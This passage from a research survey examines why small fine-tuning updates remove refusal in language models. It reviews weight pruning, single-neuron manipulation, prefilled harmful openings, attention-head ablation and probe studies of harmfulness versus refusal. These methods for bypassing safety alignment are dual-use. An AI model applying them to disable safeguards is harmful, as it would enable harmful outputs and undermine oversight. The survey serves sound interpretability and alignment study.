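Even so, the overlap is large in newer models when measured by which units are most active. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, more than 90 percent of the units most active on ordinary tasks were also among the most active on safety-critical ones.

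### Does the set hold still?

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the same pruning method to Llama 3.1 8B and to Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Pruning removed refusal in all three. StrongREJECT scores reached 0.66 to 0.69 with no jailbreak, and these scores are better evidence than the original phrase counts.

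Removing only the selected weights within a run of five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16 percent of the model's depth, worked just as well as removing them throughout the model. The same kind of search failed for the weights that help a model write harmful answers once it has stopped refusing, because no run covering a quarter of the layers reproduced the full effect. So the search doesn't find a narrow band for every behavior.

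The size of the set depends heavily on how one scores the weights. The original score ignores whether a weight helps or hinders a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues used a signed score that makes this distinction and deleted only the weights that hinder harmful answers. They got a similar loss of refusal with about 2,600 times fewer weights, and less damage to general ability. The 3 percent figure is therefore specific to one method and one model family.

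They also report an overlap of only 0.02 percent between the two sets in Llama 3.1 8B, but this may be weak evidence that there are two separate ways to break refusal. If the figure is the shared weights as a fraction of all weights in either set, as in their other comparisons, it could not exceed about 0.04 percent even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested stability more directly in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They reasoned that if a safety region is a real feature of a model, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same region. They ran each of four published methods on ten collections, then divided the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one.

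With the gradient-based score on Llama 2 7B, the similarity between weight sets from different collections was 0.29 to 0.42, depending on how many weights were selected. Removing the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.24. The weights that are supposed to serve safety alone are therefore the least consistent. Collections on similar kinds of harm also tended to give more similar sets, so part of what the method finds is probably subject matter.

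Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a stable safety region. That seems right for a region with sharp borders, but an overlap of 0.2 across all ten sets is far above chance, since ten random selections of a few percent of the weights would share almost nothing. The results fit a stable core plus a large set of other weights that changes with the data. The overlap also depends on the method. A score based on changes in a layer's outputs gave more consistent sets for the same Llama model, with an overlap of 0.57 to 0.72 before isolation and 0.27 to 0.35 after it. A method that searches for the region inside LoRA adapters gave an overlap of only 0.01 on a Mistral model. Li and colleagues also couldn't reproduce an earlier result that identified specific "safety layers".

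### Layers, units and heads

Other researchers have searched for larger parts than single weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took the opposite approach to pruning by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counting how many refusals transferred. Their larger test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refuses and the other model answers.

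Copying all the MLP weights of a 7-billion-parameter model brought back 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights brought back 8. The MLP weights also carried over 33 of 100 mistaken refusals of harmless requests, so caution and overcaution largely transferred together. The best block of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11, restored only 13 refusals. Six of the seven blocks together restored 64, slightly more than all seven. In a second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, no single block restored more than 2 of 30.

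This need not conflict with the narrow band that Orgad and colleagues found, because the two experiments test different things. Refusal could depend on a chain of steps through much of the model. Disrupting one step would then stop refusal, but copying that step into another model would not reproduce it. A small part of the model can therefore be enough to break refusal even if refusal is not stored there.

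Studies of MLP units also find small groups linked to safety. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after preference tuning. Copying the activations of about 20,000 units, between 2.9 and 5.7 percent of the total, from the preference-tuned model into the earlier one restored over 90 percent of the tuned model's safety performance. Random groups with the same number of units in each layer did not. *Tripwire* (2026) selected the 2,500 units most associated with safety in each of three models and found almost none of them in the early layers.

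Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report the smallest part of all, a single MLP unit. Manipulating one such unit in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, raised harmful compliance to about 92 percent on average. A gentler manipulation raised it to 90 percent and lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 points. In the four Qwen3 models they could check, the unit already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests before alignment, which fits the similar finding about the refusal direction.

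This experiment shows that manipulating a single unit can override refusal, but it doesn't establish whether refusal normally depends on that unit. The manipulation pushes the unit strongly in the opposite direction from its normal response to harmful requests, rather than just switching it off. Because a unit adds to the residual stream along one fixed direction, this resembles steering the model away from refusal along that direction.

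The studies identify roughly the same parts of the model, at least for Llama. The table uses each study's own layer numbering.

| Study | What it located | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen-based models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orgad and colleagues | Short run of layers whose pruning removes refusal | 11–15 | 24–29 of 48; 40–46 of 64 |
| *Tripwire* | Layers with the most safety units | 12–16 | 15–21 of 28 |
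| Zong and colleagues | MLP block chosen first when restoring refusal | 8–11 | 8–11 of 28 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, all the estimates fall between a quarter and a half of the way up the network, and the single unit that Kazemi and colleagues found is in the same region. In the Qwen models, the estimates range from under a third of the way up to over two thirds. The models differ in size and training, and they were studied with different methods, so the estimates agree only roughly, on the middle of the network.

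The evidence conflicts most on attention heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) found that removing selected heads from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B sharply raised harmful compliance with little loss of helpfulness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by how much they contribute to the refusal direction and again found that removing a small subset was enough to undermine safety. But *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that removing up to 20 supposed safety heads from Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma models eliminated at most one refusal in about 40 to 50.

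How researchers choose the heads probably matters. Wei and colleagues found that the outputs of more than half of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B could be used to distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95 percent accuracy, yet removing the most accurate heads was a poor way to remove refusal. Many heads carry this information without causing the model to refuse.

In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that suppress refusal, and weakening 3 percent of them brought harmful outputs below 10 percent. The paper also warns that other parts of a language model can compensate for a missing head, so a null result doesn't prove that the head had no role. Still, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a null result that agrees with the one on heads. It removed 30 supposedly safety-critical components from a vision-language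 model with half its weights already pruned, and the model then refused 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent after random removals.

### Models made of experts

Safety could also be concentrated in parts of mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If some experts specialize in harmful requests, refusal might depend on those experts.

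Some evidence for this view comes from models with many small experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that treating about 10 to 15 percent of the experts in each layer as safety-critical gave the best balance of safety and utility in OLMoE and a Qwen model. As with the isolation step in Llama 2, the selection of safety experts in *RASET* (2026) became more precise once the experimenters excluded experts that are active on requests of every kind.

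Results look different for Mixtral, where *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found few apparent safety experts. Mixtral has eight large experts per layer and uses two for each token, while OLMoE chooses eight out of 64. The paper suggests that when experts are fewer and larger, each one has to handle a wider range of work.

Yet Lermen and colleagues' adapters removed nearly all of Mixtral's refusals too. A small update can therefore remove a model's refusals even if the model has no obvious safety experts, though refusal may still be concentrated in particular weights or directions inside the experts.

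### From few weights to small updates

Knowing exactly which weights are safety-critical would not fully explain why small low-rank updates can remove safety behavior. Wei and colleagues chose which weights to delete, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights to fit its training examples without being given a list of the safety-critical ones.

A change to a small set of weights also need not be low-rank. Setting the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to zero changes only about 0.02 percent of its entries, but if no diagonal entry was already zero, the change has rank 4,096, and no low-rank adapter could reproduce it. The small set can also have more parameters than an adapter. The 2.4 percent of weights removed from Llama 2 7B is roughly 150 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for the same matrices trains about 20 million.

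The weight-level result therefore gives little direct reason to expect low-rank updates to work. The rank-level result gives a better reason, because subtracting six isolated ranks from a matrix is an update of rank at most six. Like the rank-one edit, the rank-level result proves that a suitable low-rank change exists.

Whether training finds such a change depends on the data, and with harmful examples it plausibly can. Training uses gradients to update each weight, and the importance score is a weight times a gradient. When the examples train the model to comply, the weights that strongly influence refusal should therefore tend to get large updates, even if no one has identified them beforehand.

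The effect of benign data is harder to explain because such data contain no reward for answering harmful requests. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) still found that ordinary fine-tuning can disturb safety disproportionately. It compared how far training moved each layer's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the change in one layer was 2.27 times as large on harmful requests. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaked at between 1.25 and 1.50, in layers 15 to 19. A probe could still recognize harmful requests with 98 percent accuracy in both models, but a probe for the decision to refuse stopped working. Training can therefore affect the layers relevant to safety disproportionately without being aimed at them, though the excess was modest in the larger model.

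Other evidence suggests that a model can still refuse after the parts associated with refusal are damaged. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tracked MLP units that distinguish harmful from benign requests in five code-writing models. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had 4,524 such units, under 1 percent of the total. Harmful fine-tuning suppressed many of them. A defended version of the training improved refusal without restoring them all, so the paper concludes that no fixed set of units governs refusal.

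Fine-tuning may not need to change the mapped weights, either. Wei and colleagues found that it could remove refusal even with those weights frozen. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no cleanly separate part of weight space for safety updates.

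## The view that safety training changed how answers begin

The third explanation is that safety training mostly changed how the model begins its answers, so the weak point in refusal may be the start of the answer rather than a particular part of the model. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. An answer that begins with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and one that begins with the first step of a recipe usually continues to the second. On this view, the model still recognizes a harmful request, but that recognition is only weakly connected to the first words of a refusal.

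### Safety a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called the problem shallow safety alignment. They started from the observation that refusals usually begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

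They then gave the same requests to the base versions of both models, with and without fixing the first few words of each answer. When the opening was not fixed, GPT-4 judged 68.6 percent of the Llama base model's answers and 85.4 percent of the Gemma base model's to be harmful. When every answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures were 2.1 and 1.0 percent. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make it look safe by changing only the opening words of its answers.

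To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues went through harmful answers token by token and measured how far the aligned model's probabilities for the next token differed from the base model's. In both families the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. This matters because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

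Suppose the two factors are 0.8 and 0.9 in a base model, so their product is 0.72. Training that cuts the first factor to 0.001 lowers the product to 0.0009, even if the second factor stays at 0.9. But anything that supplies the opening raises the probability to 0.9.

Llama 2 7B Chat almost never wrote a harmful answer unaided, but it did so 42.1 percent of the time when its answer was started with the first 5 tokens of one, and 57.0 percent with 40 tokens. The second figure is still below the base model's 68.6 percent without supplied tokens, so safety training probably has some effect beyond the opening too.

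The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's answers open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer that it would have to break off.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples most strongly affects the first few tokens of an answer, the same tokens that safety training mainly changed. The aligned model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the loss and gradients are largest on those tokens. In one run, Qi and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six training steps, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer.

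Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning the model while constraining how its answers begin. They multiplied the gradient for each token by a factor that starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as training makes that token more probable than it was in the aligned model. The factor falls quickly for the first five tokens and slowly for the rest, so training can change most of the answer but not its opening. The table shows harmful compliance after fine-tuning with and without this constraint.

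| Training data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, constrained | Gemma 7B, ordinary | Gemma 7B, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

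The constraint also weakens training overall, because so much of the gradient on harmful examples comes from the first tokens. This may explain part of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it, since the models still learned the benign tasks almost as well as without the constraint. The largest drop was in the Llama model's math score, which fell from 41.7 percent without the constraint to 37.4 percent with it.

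A second experiment is less favorable to the view. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model complied only 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57.0 percent. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on benign data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break its safety, though in several cases less completely. This suggests that shallowness is not the only reason refusal is easy to remove, because otherwise making safety deeper should have helped more.

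Later measurements confirm that standard training mostly affects the start of an answer and that other training can affect more of it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference tuning suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard preference tuning and 9.0 after a version that presents training examples in stages. The first figure is well above zero, so standard tuning also affects these later tokens, although its effect is concentrated in the first few.

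Refusal also nearly disappears when the answer format leaves no room to open with a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, either open-ended or with the answer restricted to a single letter. The models refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the single-letter ones. In the single-letter format, their accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on ones they never refused.

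In the Llama model, when the question is open-ended, the probability of a refusing first word rises gradually from about layer 11. When the question is multiple-choice, the model settles on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusing word stays near zero throughout. The knowledge was available in both cases, and whether the model refused depended on the kind of first token it was about to write.

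### Recognizing harm and refusing are different things

None of this establishes that a model which has stopped refusing still recognizes harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for that recognition in the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed tokens that software adds after a request to mark where the assistant's answer should begin. The model has read the whole request by both points. In a forum post about the work, they explain that they chose these positions because chat models refuse much less when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

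The most informative cases are the harmful requests that the model wrongly answers and the harmless ones that it wrongly refuses. When the model answers a harmful request, its activations at the request's last token lie near those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the template's last token lie near those for harmless requests that it answers. Wrongly refused harmless requests show the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that activations at the first position track whether the request is harmful, and those at the second track whether the model is about to refuse.

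The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives the familiar refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is only about 0.1, according to the slides by Zhao and colleagues, so they are nearly unrelated. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so observing refusals isn't enough to distinguish them.

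To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues appended to each request a question about whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For a request about baking a cake, the model's answer is normally "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

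A reader of the forum post objected that "No" is a real answer here, not a refusal. The reply was that the direction mainly makes the model produce words that express refusal, including "No". This weakens the test somewhat, because the refusal direction may be why the model keeps saying "No", and a change in its judgment of harm could go undetected. The test still establishes that the two directions do different things.

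Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is much the same for all of them. They suggest that this is why training a model to accept harmful requests in one area can weaken its refusals everywhere. They also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal.

The signal also persists once the model has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through answers. Activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer went on, and much better than those at the answer's own tokens. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and trains models to link the two directions.

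### What benign fine-tuning leaves intact

Cao and colleagues published the most thorough test of the view in November 2026, in a study of benign fine-tuning. A drop in refusals could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, or that it still does but refuses less often, and refusal rates alone don't show which.

They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned models, 120 with LoRA and 18 with full fine-tuning. The models came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were ordinary: general instructions from two sources, coding instructions, school math problems and medical exam questions. They counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. By that measure, refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions, nearly all of which had been trained on instructions. Training on math or medical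 questions did not weaken refusal, except that math weakened it in one model, OLMo 2 13B. Chance also affected the results, since repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed harmful compliance by 5 points and once by 26.

On each aligned model, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests, one for each layer at each of the two positions. They then applied these probes to the fine-tuned versions without refitting them, to test whether the information was still where it had been in the aligned model. Newly fitted probes would show only that the information was somewhere in the activations.

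Two measures describe how well the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It barely changes when two groups that are far apart move closer without overlapping. The second measure therefore divides the distance between the two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within them, and compares the result with the aligned model's. A value of 1 means that the probe separates the groups as well as it did in the aligned model.

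At the request's last token, the probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly. The AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including a Ministral 8B version that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests, and the separation was between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original size. The activations had moved, often by half the distance between the two groups or more, but this did not bring the groups together along the probe's direction.

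At the template's last token, the separation fell to a median of 0.38 of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, and to 0.87 where it had not. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. In the versions with weakened refusal, the distance between the averages shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. With the aligned model's cutoff, the probe missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3 percent at the request.

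The drift also correlates closely with behavior. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87, and within single models it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. At the request's last token, the correlation was only 0.16. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation had already fallen to about half by an eighth of the way through training, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

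The same pattern holds for individual requests. The table shows three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B before and after LoRA training on general instructions. On the scale used, 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones.

| Request | At the request's last token | At the template's last token | Answer after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
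| How to steal and misuse personal information | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses with a stock sentence |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

All three still look harmful at the end of the request. At the end of the template, the one the model answers is indistinguishable from an average harmless request. The third has moved most of the way toward that average, but the model still declines it, so the score there indicates a tendency to answer or refuse but doesn't determine which the model does.

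### How far the probes can be trusted

A probe shows what information can be read from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The drift at the template's last token may cause the loss of refusal or only accompany it.

Any fine-tuning run would cause some change at the template's last token, because the model computes the first word of its answer there and fine-tuning trains that word. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted probes for the length of a request, which has nothing to do with harm. These probes also lost separation there, down to 0.58 where refusal had weakened and 0.72 where it had not, so part of the loss comes from a general disturbance. But the harmfulness probe lost much more than the length probe where refusal had weakened and less where it had not, which a general disturbance would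 not produce.

Part of the measured loss of separation comes from using a frozen probe fitted to the original model. When Cao and colleagues fitted new linear probes to each fine-tuned model, the separation at the template's last token where refusal had weakened was 0.67 of the original, compared with 0.38 using the frozen probe. Some of the information had moved to where the old probe couldn't detect it.

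The near-perfect scores at the request also partly reflect the test set, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the aligned models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. Where refusal had weakened, the request's last token kept a median of 0.84 of its separation on these requests, while the template's last token kept 0.46. The request's last token therefore still kept more of its separation, but not all of it, on unfamiliar requests. With the original cutoff, the aligned models' probes flagged only 27 to 51 percent of the unfamiliar harmful requests at the request's last token, so a monitor built this way would need careful calibration.

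A high probe score after harmful fine-tuning is no sign that any safety training remains. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that frozen probes still rank harmful requests above harmless ones after such fine-tuning, but also that base models separate the two almost as well as aligned models do. The model therefore largely learned this surviving distinction in pretraining. This is consistent with the view that safety training changed how answers begin, and it agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found in base models.

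Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters and no fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Their claims about behavior also exclude models that reason before answering. They tried one such model, but it almost stopped reasoning after training on instructions, so its answers before and after training were not comparable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature of the loss to place the break at the same step.

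### Where the model writes its refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced how recognizing a harmful request leads to refusal in 18 pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At each point in the residual stream, they computed which words the model would favor if it had to answer immediately, and took the log odds of refusing words against complying ones. The change in this value across an attention or MLP step measures how far that step pushed the model toward refusal. They subtracted the average change for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, so that a step counts only if it responds to harm.

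Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, best from the attention outputs in early layers, and post-training did not systematically improve this. It did increase the amount of refusal written by the MLPs in all 18 pairs, but the amount written by attention rose in only 12. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive writing before post-training and 64 percent after it. The MLPs' writing also became more specific to refusing words, going from 1.1 times their writing toward comparable sets of other words to 4.2 times.

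The timing also fits this view. In six models that reason before they answer, harmfulness remained readable during the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote little refusal until the answer was about to start. With reasoning turned off, the MLPs' total contribution to refusal at that point had a median of 13.9 on a natural-log scale, which means they raised the odds of a refusing first word about a million times more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Attention's contribution was slightly negative.

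An experiment by Weng and colleagues supports a causal connection. Altering the outputs of early attention layers shifted the final odds of a refusal, and resetting later MLP outputs to their original values undid much more of this shift than resetting later attention outputs did.

These late layers don't match the middle layers that the pruning studies found. The difference may come from the measurement, which detects refusal only once it takes the form of words. If refusal were determined halfway up the network in some other form, the measurement would detect it only later, when an MLP turns it into a preference for "I cannot". Cao and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the models that kept refusal and those that lost it began to differ between 30 and 69 percent of the way up.

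In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, the adapters changed only attention matrices, yet the harmfulness probes lost the most separation in the MLP outputs. An update can evidently affect refusal by changing the inputs to the MLPs that produce it, without changing the MLPs themselves, much as Chhabra and colleagues found in the medical Llama model.

Safety training also seems to change the weights in a limited way. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning*, Jain and colleagues (2024) built artificial requests that combine a task, such as designing something, with an object, such as a cycle or a bomb. They trained models on these requests with three common safety training methods and, where they could, checked the results on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. All three methods changed the MLP weights only minimally, and the changes acted specifically on unsafe requests.

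Jain and colleagues examined mainly the last two layers, where safe and unsafe requests form the most distinct clusters. They report that the change safety training made to an MLP matrix there writes largely along directions that the original matrix doesn't write to. For example, the original matrix's outputs might always have zero as their third entry. Safety training adds a small correction that puts a number there when the request is unsafe, so later layers can treat unsafe requests differently while ordinary outputs stay as they were. This makes the safety behavior fragile, because removing the correction restores the old behavior and changes nothing else. Jailbreaks get around this correction without any change to the weights. Their activations lie closer to those of safe requests, so the model handles them as safe.

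### Why a small update would be enough

On this view, an update that removes refusal only has to change whether the model begins its answer by refusing or complying. Once the answer begins with compliance, the model tends to continue it, as it does with other text. The update doesn't have to teach the model about harmful subjects, which it already learned about in pretraining, or stop it from recognizing harm.

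That change can be small. Suppose an aligned model begins with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time and with help the rest of the time, so the log odds of helping are about −6.9. To make it help 90 percent of the time, an update has to raise the log odds to about 2.2, a shift of 9.1. The score for each possible first word is the dot product of the model's final activation and a fixed vector for that word, so the difference between two words' scores depends on a single direction in that activation. A rank-one change to one of the last matrices could in principle shift the activation far enough along that direction.

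An update that acts at the start of an answer affects requests on every topic, because every answer begins after the same template tokens. This may be another reason Lermen and colleagues' adapter worked on topics it wasn't trained on. The rest of the answer draws on abilities the update hasn't changed, so exam scores should barely change, as they found.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken whatever carries the harmfulness signal from the request to the start of the answer, rather than add a constant push toward helpful openings. A constant push would move harmless requests along with harmful ones, and Cao and colleagues found that harmless requests stayed in place. A rank-one change can also scale down a signal along one direction, so the conclusion about the update's size still holds.

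This view explains the effect of benign data less well. Answers to math problems and medical questions, like answers to general instructions, don't open with refusals, yet training on the math and medical answers mostly left refusal intact. Perhaps their openings are so specific to the task that a model learns to use them only there, whereas answers to general instructions open in ways that suit almost any request, including a harmful one. If so, how much benign training weakens refusal depends on how closely the openings of its answers resemble the way the model would begin a harmful answer, not on how much the training changes the weights.

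## The view that low rank is enough for most changes of behavior

The fourth explanation is that a large pretrained model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning brings out, so nearly any change in its behavior needs only a small update. On this view, a low-rank adapter can remove refusal for the same reason that it can teach a model to write database queries. The other three explanations, based on a single direction, a small set of weights and the first few tokens of an answer, assume instead that something about refusal makes it unusually easy to remove.

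### Intrinsic dimension

The idea is older than LoRA. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta asked how a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a task from hundreds or thousands of examples. They suspected that learning the task takes far fewer dimensions than the model has weights.

To test this, they froze all D weights of a model and trained only d new numbers, with d much smaller than D:

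new weights = original weights + P(trained numbers)

P is a fixed random projection that turns the d trained numbers into D numbers, one for each weight in the model. For a model with three weights and d = 1, P might multiply the one trained number t by (0.5, −0.2, 0.8). Training then changes the weights by 0.5t, −0.2t and 0.8t, so the weights can only change in fixed proportion to each other. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result, defined here as 90 percent of the score from training all the weights. If training all the weights gives 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent.

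For RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, the intrinsic dimension was 207 on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. It was 774 on a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples. For BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, the intrinsic dimensions on these tasks were 1,608 and 8,030. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of their test tasks kept falling as pretraining went on, because fine-tuning has less to add when a model already represents language well.

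The 90 percent target is lenient for yes-or-no tasks, because a model can reach much of the target score by always giving the more common answer. Intrinsic dimension also differs from rank, since it counts trained numbers across the whole model, while rank counts directions within each matrix. A random projection generally makes a full-rank change to every matrix even when d is 1, whereas a rank-one adapter for a large model trains millions of numbers. This result therefore shows that training few numbers can be enough, but experiments with LoRA are needed to show that changing few directions is enough.

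### How small an adapter can be

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the most systematic of these experiments. It compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On supervised datasets of general instructions and reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. After that point, they learned less from each further example rather than hitting a fixed limit.

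In reinforcement learning, even rank one matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the training supplies. If each attempt at a math problem is scored right or wrong, the score provides at most one bit. Their experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the training supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. Supervised training can supply information with every token, so it uses up an adapter's capacity much faster.

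The data sets that researchers use to remove refusal are probably far below this limit. A few hundred answers of a few hundred tokens each contain roughly 100,000 tokens. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for other businesses, trained adapters to write up clinical notes and found that ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. Rank 8 still kept up with full fine-tuning at that size.

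An adapter's position in the model matters as well as its size. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone with about the same number of trained parameters. Cao and colleagues' adapters changed only attention matrices and still weakened refusal, so losing refusal doesn't seem to require the most capable kind of adapter.

Later work trains far fewer parameters than a rank-one adapter has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built their updates from the directions that each weight matrix already uses most strongly, and let many matrices share the same few trained parameters. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K, a school math test, from 76 to 91 percent.

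Part of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. In another comparison in the same paper, the model scores 88.2 percent before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 numbers raises this only to 91.8. The harder tests give stronger evidence. The average across six math benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2 percent.

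Supervised training did much worse with 13 numbers, reaching only 83 percent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Most experiments that remove refusal use supervised training, so we can't conclude that 13 numbers would be enough to remove it.

A low-rank update can match full fine-tuning on the intended task yet change the weights differently and have different side effects. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular values and directions.

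### Adding refusal with a rank-one adapter

If low rank is enough for most changes, adding refusal should be about as easy as removing it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, using three open reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training a model to reason at length often weakens its refusals. Full fine-tuning on examples of refusal restores them but makes the model worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

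Rank-one adapters on the MLP layers made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and scores in mathematics, science and programming changed little. Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank only in the 14-billion-parameter model, where rank one gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. Adapters on 16 middle layers out of 48 did almost as well as those on all 48, and better than those on early or late layers. This fits the pruning studies, which also pointed to the middle of the network.

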